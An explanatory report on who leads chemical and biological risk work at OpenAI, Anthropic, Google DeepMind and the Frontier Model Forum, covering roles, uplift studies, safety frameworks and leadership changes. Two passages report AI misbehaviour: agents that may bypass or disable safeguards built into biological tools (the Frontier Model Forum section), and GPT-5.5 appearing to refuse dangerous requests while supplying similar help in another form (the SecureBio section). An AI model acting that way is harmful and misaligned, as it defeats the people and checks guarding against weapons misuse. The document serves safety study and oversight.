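# Who leads biological and chemical risk work at frontier AI companies

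## What the work consists of and how companies divide it

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models: systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on almost any subject. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. All three employ people to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and to prevent it. They recruit virologists and chemists for this, but also machine-learning engineers, intelligence analysts and people who know their way around Congress. Most companies file the work under CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (Anthropic and Google DeepMind often add an E for explosives.)

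### Why a general-purpose model raises the concern

Much of biology and chemistry is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that can help a doctoral student work out why an experiment failed can give the same help to someone who intends harm. Refusing all biology questions would avoid the problem, but the companies want scientists to use their models. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), written with the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, describes AI both as a possible source of misuse and as "a critical tool for our response" to outbreaks.

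*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published on 31 July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit industry body through which the large AI developers share safety and security practices, describes two ways a model could increase risk. It could lower the barriers to entry by giving novices instruction and troubleshooting that used to take years of training to acquire, even if it knows nothing new to science. It could also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts go further than they could alone. A company needs different tests for each, since watching novices at work reveals little about what an expert might gain.

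Companies therefore measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as web search. An answer that looks alarming provides no uplift if a search engine would have served as well. Companies build these measurements into a safety framework, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a released model, including refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), account bans, and vetted access for approved users.

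Biosecurity, strictly, means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology to cause harm, while biosafety means preventing accidents. The companies use both words loosely, so a job title is weak evidence of what its holder does. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* job deals with malicious users. In an advertisement for a biosecurity research scientist, Google DeepMind used "biosecurity" to cover natural and accidental risks as well as intentional ones.

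### How the work divides into jobs

The companies' job advertisements are more informative than the job titles. But an advertisement is evidence only of what a company wanted when it was hiring, not of who got the job or whether the job later changed.

Part of the work is measuring what a model can do. At OpenAI, this is part of Preparedness, its name for the team and framework that deal with severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* role, advertised in an undated listing that is now closed, involves designing evaluations (tests of a model's abilities) around realistic threats, writing the scoring rules, and keeping old tests up to date. The results go to the company's leadership at launch time and into the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model.

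OpenAI's specialist in red teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker, belongs to Intelligence and Investigations, the team that looks for abuse of the company's products. The specialist also runs the "bio bounty" programme, which rewards outside researchers for useful findings about biological risk, and does the final biological-risk review before any award.

Two teams at Anthropic work on measurement. The Frontier Red Team tests what the company's models mean for national security. Its *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* was to set thresholds of concern from the biosecurity literature and develop new evaluations with outside partners. The *Research Manager, Biological Safety* was to be responsible for the quality of capability evaluations, but works in Safeguards, the organisation that builds Anthropic's protective measures. It is unclear from the advertisements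 whether the work moved from one team to the other or whether they share it.

Google DeepMind has sought to hire laboratory scientists. Its *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation* carries out biology evaluations in person and explains the results to senior executives. The *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)* does similar work on chemical risk in the same team. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* also lists a London post for a lead threat modeller, who works out how an attacker could plausibly use a model.

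Building the safeguards is a different job, closer to software engineering. OpenAI's *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2025) designs and oversees every layer of protection "from prevention to enforcement" across the company's products. OpenAI asked for deep learning, software engineering and experience deploying safeguards at scale, and listed background knowledge of biosecurity only as "nice to have". Anthropic wanted more biology from its research manager. It required knowledge of modern laboratory methods and familiarity with dual-use rules, and preferred eight years of hands-on life science experience. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* builds defences for Gemini against CBRN misuse and other dangers.

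Anthropic describes the main difficulty as precision. Nearly everyone who asks Claude about biology is a legitimate user, so even small error rates matter a great deal. For illustration, if one user in a million were an attacker and a classifier wrongly flagged one innocent user in a thousand, it would flag about a thousand innocent people for every attacker it caught. A stricter classifier lets fewer attackers through but drives more scientists elsewhere. The research manager's team has to measure that trade-off on real traffic and decide when a safeguard is ready.

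Rule-writers define what a classifier should catch, and OpenAI divides its rule-writing between two roles. The *Model Policy Manager* decides how models should respond to chemical and biological requests, and sorts the risks into categories that engineers can use in training and testing. The *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* writes rules for users, covering what they may do, what happens when they break the rules, and which institutions qualify for trusted access to more capable biological systems. OpenAI wants this manager to think about "actor, environment, and trajectory — not just prompt content". The same question can be routine from a university laboratory and worrying from an anonymous account that has been working towards it for weeks. Anthropic divides its rules partly by type of weapon, with a separate *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*.

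Investigators look at real accounts. At Anthropic, the *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* detects and disrupts attempted misuse. The *Threat Intel Manager, CBRN-E & Advanced Weapons* (2026) builds the team, leads the hardest cases, and is responsible for decisions on escalation and enforcement. Those cases depend on scientific judgement about whether someone is curious, doing legitimate research, or trying to make a weapon. Anthropic called the investigative function "emerging" in July 2026.

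The remaining job is dealing with governments, and Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Biotech* (2026) is the clearest example. The person in this role is the company's main representative on biotechnology to Congress, federal agencies and allied governments. The duties include partnerships on DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check what is ordered and who orders it. Another duty, which Anthropic listed first, is promoting American competitiveness in biotechnology. So the person who explains biological risk to officials also makes the case for using AI in biology, which is not a contradiction but is relevant when reading testimony.

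The biotech policy post is also the only one of these for which the employer specified a reporting line. It reports to the head of national security policy, and the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* profile lists Chhabra, a former White House official, in that position. For the other posts, the companies named a team but no manager. A second copy of OpenAI's *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* gives that post's salary and marks it closed. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2026) gives the date of the model policy post.

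| Post | Team | Background sought | Date posted | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research lead, chemical and biological risk | Safety Systems | Deep learning, safeguards at scale | 23 September 2025 | $460,000 |
| OpenAI: model policy manager | Model Policy, within Safety Systems | Chemistry, biology or biosecurity; policy for AI models | 10 February 2026 | $207,000–295,000 |
| OpenAI: biosecurity policy manager | Product Policy | Seven years or equivalent in biology, biosecurity, product policy or related fields | Undated | $261,000–290,000 |
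| OpenAI: biosafety red-teaming specialist | Intelligence and Investigations | Eight years of technical CBRN work | Undated | $158,400–320,000 |
| Anthropic: research manager, biological safety | Safeguards | Team management, programming, modern biology | No firm date | $405,000–485,000 |
| Anthropic: threat intelligence manager | Threat Intelligence, within Safeguards | Weapons expertise, leading investigations | Listed 21 July 2026 | $375,000–455,000 |
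| Anthropic: biotech policy lead | National security policy | Biotech policy, top-secret clearance | 20 July 2026 | $295,000–345,000 |
| Google DeepMind: principal virologist | Responsible Development and Innovation | Virology doctorate or equivalent; 15 years with dangerous pathogens | 29 July 2026 | $307,000–427,000 |

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in mid-July for people to prevent misuse of its models, in fields ranging from nuclear weapons to financial scams. A spokesperson told Axios that the job titles specify the exact harm to help find the right candidates.

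### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies do some of the work together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Membership* page still lists those six companies in 2026. Members must show that they can build frontier models, have a record of safety work, and commit to at least three years of funding. The forum may get a rival. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) relayed a report in September that three of the six plan a body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

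The founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced Chris Meserole as its executive director on 25 October 2023. His background is in technology policy, and he had directed the initiative on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. ExecutiveBiz's *Chris Meserole Named Frontier Model Forum Executive Director* listed his duties as advancing safety research, identifying best practices, and sharing knowledge with academics and policymakers. He has since spoken for the Forum before Congress.

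The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year (*Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025). Each member has a seat on the board, and in December 2025 executives in policy, global affairs and responsible AI held the six seats: Nicole Foster of Amazon, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI.

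The Frontier Model Forum's biological expertise is in its AI-Bio workstream, where members' specialists and outside scientists compare threat models, evaluations and safeguards. The workstream mostly produces short briefs. One from March 2025 proposes three tiers for reporting the results of biological evaluations: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept inside the company. As the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page explains, publishing in this field can itself spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. That risk is a fair reason to withhold test results but a weaker reason to withhold the names of the people in charge.

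The Frontier Model Forum has looked for someone to run this workstream day to day. According to its job posting, *AI Biosecurity Manager*, this person would work with the director of programs, organise the expert workshops, draft the briefs, and handle biological matters under the members' information-sharing agreement. The posting gives an application deadline of 15 January 2025, but members signed that agreement only in March 2025, so the Forum probably meant 2026. The Forum has not publicly named anyone to the role, and its *Publications* page, which lists news and papers up to 31 July 2026, includes no announcement of an appointment.

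The Frontier Model Forum has also helped pay for tests that the companies can use, through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the Forum's founding members and philanthropists. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two. The non-profit SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions with text and images that test whether a model can give practical help with problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights produced a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. These question sets are cheap to run on every new model, but they measure only a model's knowledge and explanations. The Forum has co-funded a laboratory study to find out whether a novice could act on those explanations at the bench.

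The July 2026 brief covers AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks by using other software, including specialised biological design tools. The Forum is concerned that an agent and its tools may together be capable of things that neither shows when tested alone. It cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable protections built into a single tool, and concludes that developers have to coordinate safeguards across the model, the tools and the systems that connect them. Monitoring also has to change, because the warning signs may be spread across many tool calls and pieces of code instead of appearing in one question and its answer. The Forum sees DNA synthesis screening as a further barrier if the others fail. If the Forum is right, companies will find it harder to keep these jobs separate, because an evaluator, a safeguards engineer and an account investigator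 would all be studying the same long sequence of actions.

### Why "who leads this" has several answers

Even the broadest role advertised, research lead at OpenAI, shares leadership of the work with others. The advertisement told applicants they would work with "risk modeling leadership", so someone else was already in charge of deciding which dangers the safeguards had to address. OpenAI's model policy manager is responsible for what a model may explain, and its product policy manager for who may use it and how. These people work in at least two departments, and a journalist could reasonably describe any of them as leading on biological risk.

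Executives whose responsibilities go far beyond biology decide whether to release a model or hold it back, and the specialists advise them. Anthropic's research manager makes "deployment recommendations that leadership can act on". Google DeepMind comes closest to an exception. It called its chemist's role "pivotal in deciding when and how" its most advanced systems reach the world, but the duties it then listed are to run evaluations and inform mitigation.

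At Anthropic, the biotech policy lead works in Washington and the research manager works in San Francisco. The policy lead is supposed to turn the technical teams' findings into proposals for government. The phrase "Anthropic's biosecurity lead" could refer to either of them, or to a scientist on the Frontier Red Team.

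## The first people in charge, 2023 to mid-2025

### Anthropic's first project

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with outside experts. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited researchers who study the spread of weapons of mass destruction to try early versions. Lauren Kahn was one of them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023).

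Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that began testing language models in February 2023. Its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, described the work that December to a forum on AI convened by Senator Chuck Schumer. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023), he explained that Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about what a weapon-maker would need to know. They put each one to the model at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time.

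Gryphon then put more than a dozen questions to versions that simulated the models of several months to a year earlier, and those did significantly worse. This trend was more worrying than anything the 2023 models could do. Casagrande concluded that the same study a year earlier would probably have found the risk low, and that a year after the actual study the models might be good enough to help an attacker.

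Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, is almost certainly about the same project, since the dates and method fit, though it does not name Gryphon. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who used a version of the model without the monitoring that covers public users. The company judged that a model could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and that the danger could become real in two to three years rather than five or more. Anthropic also found that training changes and classifier filters reduced harmful answers, and it used both in its public model.

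This questioning included no comparison with a search engine, so it did not measure uplift. Casagrande called the lack of large comparisons a major shortcoming. Gryphon ran a small experiment with the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack better than teams with only the internet, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the scientific side.

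Anthropic did not at first say who had led the project. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, an undated Anthropic page written after the July post, attributes the work to a member of the company's technical staff, a former British government official who was launching a new research team. That description fits Logan Graham, who advised the British prime minister until July 2022. The CV that Graham (2025) gave to Congress lists him as head of the Frontier Red Team from November 2022, though Anthropic was still building the team in July 2023.

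### Dario Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the findings to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day before the company published them. In Amodei (2023), *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, he asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks, those arising in the next two to three years. He said that some steps in misusing biology depend on expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook, and that the models of 2023 could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw "a substantial risk" that, unless developers put guardrails in place, those systems would fill in all the missing pieces and give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

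Amodei based the extrapolation on computing power. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these figures imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. Such growth is a reason to expect much better models, but it can't be used to predict which gaps in a novice's knowledge of biology will close, or when. The senators had to rely on Anthropic's study for that, and Amodei described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail" while offering private briefings.

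He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips and models, fund research on testing, and require safety tests before release, giving priority to national security risks such as the misuse of biology. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, oversee the tests. He also accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

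### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he directed a centre on deployable machine learning. The team's remit ranged from cyberattacks to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The OpenAI team published its first large study of biological risk, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on 31 January 2024. It has thirteen authors, with the researcher Tejal Patwardhan first and Madry last. Casagrande is also an author, because Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers. Gryphon therefore had a large part in the early biological testing at both companies.

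OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version, which sometimes refused them. Everyone did five written tasks on different stages of creating a biological threat, and the human graders did not know who had used the model.

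Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. It did not save anyone time. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the effect on accuracy "at most a mild uplift".

This result was less reassuring than it sounds, because with about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI noted that the gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only overall accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. It also argued that the usual statistical standards suit this problem badly because they guard against false alarms, while a missed danger could do far more harm. The participants had only five hours, and their GPT-4 could not browse the web or analyse data, so the study may have understated how much the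 model could help a patient attacker. But it tested only what people could write down, not what they could do in a laboratory. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. The study is now a historical baseline, since it describes one model from 2023.

In July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry from the post to a job on AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on AI safety. Less than a week later, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with questions about safety. On 23 July, Altman wrote that Madry was working on a "very important research project". Kaur and Biswas (2024), reporting for Reuters, named Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng as the executives taking over. Altman described the change as "part of unifying our safety work".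 Kaur and Biswas also cited a report in The Information that Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work, so the two executives formally responsible for the team may not have run it day to day.

Neither executive stayed long. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. In April 2025, Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had changed jobs three weeks earlier, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter. He said he had drifted away from hands-on work during years in management and wanted to build things again, and he described himself as an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published that month.

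OpenAI did not replace Candela at the time. The spokesperson said that several teams now shared preparedness work, and that the company had brought all governance under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose chair served a one-year term. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired it for about two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judging which safeguards were necessary. The new framework explained the committee's role but did not name its members, so outsiders knew that Agarwal was in charge only because the spokesperson said so. The post of head of Preparedness stayed vacant until OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro in 2026.

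### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and biosecurity was among the risks it covered. Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe wrote the announcement and named no one in it as the lead for CBRN testing. Outsiders could learn even less about the testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had released the model but not a safety report for it when Obsolete reported Candela's move in April 2025.

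### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

By 2025 Anthropic's evaluators were finding it harder to call a model safe. The Frontier Red Team, led by Graham, had grown to 11 people by the time Schechner profiled it for the Wall Street Journal. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a TIME investigation, team members spent hours analysing worrying bioweapons results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but could not determine whether the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed its release by ten days.

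Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, published on 19 March 2025, reported that within a year Claude had gone from scoring below expert virologists to scoring comfortably above them on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. In a small trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift in planning, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice but were getting close to the point at which its rules required stronger protection.

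Those rules are in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its third set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give that much help. In its announcement, Anthropic called the decision precautionary and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

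The main trial behind the decision was small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times, which was within the limit of 2.8 it considered acceptable. It considered 5 or more a significant additional risk. But each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and with groups this small the true uplift could easily have been above 2.8. Anthropic decided the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

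The other results were mixed. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored above 80%, the threshold Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had reached the ASL-3 level. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it did better than experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

Chemistry played little part in the decision. Anthropic was prioritizing biology, so it ran no chemical evaluations of its own at the time and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. In practice, anyone leading CBRN evaluation at Anthropic in May 2025 was leading work on biology.

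The Frontier Red Team wrote a report on what Claude Opus 4 could do, and the separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised it. Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decided which safeguards to require. Anthropic had appointed Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the role in October 2024 to succeed another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan defended the decision in Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out helping a novice terrorist. Perrigo pointed out that the policy was voluntary and that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying.

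Amodei's forecast looks reasonable on timing, but it had not come true by May 2025. In July 2023, he warned that systems able to fill in all the missing pieces could arrive between July 2025 and July 2026. Just before that period began, his company had a model that more than doubled people's scores on a planning exercise, but every participant in the trial still made critical errors.

The forecast is also hard to prove wrong. Amodei predicted a risk, and only if developers failed to add guardrails, which Anthropic then did. The trial with the safeguards removed is the nearest thing to a test of it, but it was a paper exercise, and Anthropic admitted that it did not know how uplift on an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world. The company had made the forecast, set the thresholds and organised the trial, although the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outsiders soon took up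 the question of whether such tests measure what matters, among them Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

### OpenAI takes the same precaution

OpenAI reached a similar point within weeks. On 18 June 2025, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology. Under its Preparedness Framework, a High model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. This threshold is close to Anthropic's ASL-3. OpenAI committed not to release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risk.

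According to the statement, OpenAI trained its models to answer dual-use questions in general terms and leave out step-by-step instructions. Automated monitors checked for suspicious biological activity across its products and could block an answer or trigger a human review. OpenAI tested these defences by pairing biologists with people skilled at tricking models, since few testers were good at both.

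No individual signed the statement, but Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, spoke for the company. Fortune (2025) reported that he told Axios OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level. For decisions on particular models, the Safety Advisory Group would assess the remaining risk and advise OpenAI's leadership, and a board committee would oversee the result.

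The first such decision came in July, with ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI was treating it as High capability. Like Anthropic, OpenAI made this decision without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised the precaution on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. OpenAI had concluded that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, so it looked for sustained misuse as well as blocking individual requests. Teran thought the real test would be how quickly the company could spot this misuse and step in.

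If Agarwal served her full one-year term, she chaired the group that advised on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision while the company had no head of Preparedness.

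## Who has led the work since mid-2025

### OpenAI fills the vacancy and then changes the job

In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a head of Preparedness, about nine months after Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up the role. Candela was by then running the company's recruiting. The base salary was $550,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The new head would develop threat models, run evaluations, set risk thresholds, and decide when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. OpenAI wanted experience in large technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance, so it was looking for someone who could manage severe risks in general, not necessarily someone who knew biology.

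In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Sam Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Altman also planned to work with Scandinaro on changes across the company, which suggests the job is broader than running one team.

Scandinaro held the post for about six months, during which the management above it changed. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had taken over safety systems from Lilian Weng in 2024. His work covered the Preparedness evaluations and model alignment. According to a Wired report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice-president of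 research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. Jain had already led safety teams at the company (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

Sandhini Agarwal left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Her one-year term as chair of the Safety Advisory Group should have ended months earlier, so her departure did not necessarily leave the group without a chair.

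On 17 August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this the next day. A spokesperson told the technology site Engadget that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness and that this was the only change to the team. Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

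The two accounts disagree about whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that nobody disputes the division of responsibilities by subject. In both accounts, someone senior is responsible for biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI says this person reports to Jain.

OpenAI did not name that person. It could be whoever became research lead for chemical and biological risk, a job OpenAI advertised in September 2025. The titles are similar, but this is only a guess, because the advertised job was to design safeguards and Preparedness also measures what models can do.

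The reorganisation matters more for comparisons between risks. A head of Preparedness could weigh a worrying result in biology against one in cybersecurity, and argue for more staff or a delay on that basis. Jain can do the same, but also has to run the rest of the company's safety work. It is unclear whether Jain has the job permanently. OpenAI's August statement called Jain "our head of safety" without the word "interim", which could reflect a decision or just a spokesperson's shorthand.

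### Rosalind Biodefense

During these changes, OpenAI gave selected biologists access to a more capable model, GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences introduced in April 2026. Its first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI restricted the model to organisations that do legitimate research, aim to improve human health, and have strong security controls. Yunyun Wang, the company's life sciences product lead, said in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) that OpenAI wanted as much use as possible while limiting the potential for misuse. Vetting customers is a safeguard, but it is also part of Wang's job of making the product succeed.

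Rosalind Biodefense followed on 29 May. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes its two parts. In the first, the company pays for outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch tools for defence against outbreaks, such as early detection and epidemic modelling. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first developers to take part, works on DNA synthesis screening. In the second, OpenAI gives selected public-health and biodefence bodies in the American government and its allies access to the model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using it to research medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using it to work on faster vaccine development.

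OpenAI has not publicly named who runs the programme. At the launch, it quoted only a co-founder of Fourth Eon and a director at Livermore. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several federal agencies, but the company disclosed this on background, meaning that the speaker was not named. Officials in Washington therefore probably know who runs the programme.

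The missing name matters more than it would for an ordinary product, because someone at OpenAI has to decide which institutions count as trustworthy. Buntz noted that President Trump had just postponed an executive order that would have created a government process to review the most powerful models before release. That left OpenAI to set its own terms for government access in biology. Part of that judgement belongs to the biosecurity policy manager OpenAI advertised for.

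A month later, OpenAI published a broader plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), under its corporate name alone. It covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Its five parts are access for defenders, medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and response, and measurement. The measurement part, which is closest to the older Preparedness work, commits OpenAI to testing both how far its models could increase the risk of misuse and how much they help defenders.

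The plan also bars approved users from using their access to plan, carry out or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful. OpenAI can narrow or withdraw that access if circumstances change.

On 11 September, OpenAI ended the research preview of GPT-Rosalind and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated 30 October, covers the next version and has sections on Preparedness evaluations in biology and chemistry and on the matching safeguards. The evaluations therefore continued after July, whatever happened to the team that month.

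### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

Yo Shavit, who worked on national security policy at OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of its co-founders, left for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of the company. In May 2025, Shavit was thinking about how to prepare for models that could seriously help someone start a pandemic. He and Zaremba had both begun talking to SecureBio while at OpenAI, and they continued after moving to the Foundation. In 2026 the Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million.

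SecureBio, which wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, also evaluates models for several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The grant pays for its other division, which looks for new outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The division doesn't choose in advance what to look for, so it could notice an engineered pathogen that no standard test covers. The grant will expand this monitoring and speed up results.

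A SecureBio staff member who worked on the grant published an account of the doubts about it. Colleagues first responded to the talks by suggesting that OpenAI could start by not making models that can help attackers. The staff member thought this was largely fair but argued that other companies were advancing just as quickly, so the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped.

One worry was that SecureBio might go easier on OpenAI's models in the hope of another grant, and the Foundation's board is almost identical to the company's. The staff member replied that the two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and that the grant gives neither OpenAI nor the Foundation formal control over what SecureBio publishes. The main evidence of SecureBio's independence was that it published criticisms of GPT-5.5 after evaluating the model in April 2026, when the Foundation had not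 yet decided on the grant. The most serious criticism was that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request and then supplied much the same help in another form.

That is good evidence, since SecureBio had millions of dollars at stake when it published. But it is a single case, and the incentive outlasts the grant, because an organisation that has grown on a large grant will want another. The staff member accepted that there could be a "subtle drift" towards generosity without anyone asking for it, and invited outsiders to point out unfairly positive evaluations. According to the account, SecureBio also has a closer financial tie to companies than the grant, because they usually pay for its evaluations of their own models. OpenAI paid for the one of GPT-5.5.

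The second worry was that better outbreak detection might make AI companies feel safer and relax their safeguards. The staff member thought this effect was real but small. The grant would bring earlier warning of an attack without preventing it, and it covers only one of several ways biology could cause large-scale harm. Companies would still have their reputations, legal liability and consciences to consider. The staff member was more concerned that OpenAI might cite the grant as proof that it was doing its part, and so avoid pressure to take more expensive measures.

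The argument about size is convincing for this grant. It would be weaker if many such grants together made outbreaks much easier to contain, though in that case the safeguards would also matter less.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has had less turnover among the people known to lead this work. Logan Graham was still representing the Frontier Red Team in May 2026, when he and Josh Tilstra, of Anthropic's national security programmes and policy team, led a closed briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee. The briefing was about cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*, so it confirms Graham's position but not how much time he spends on biology.

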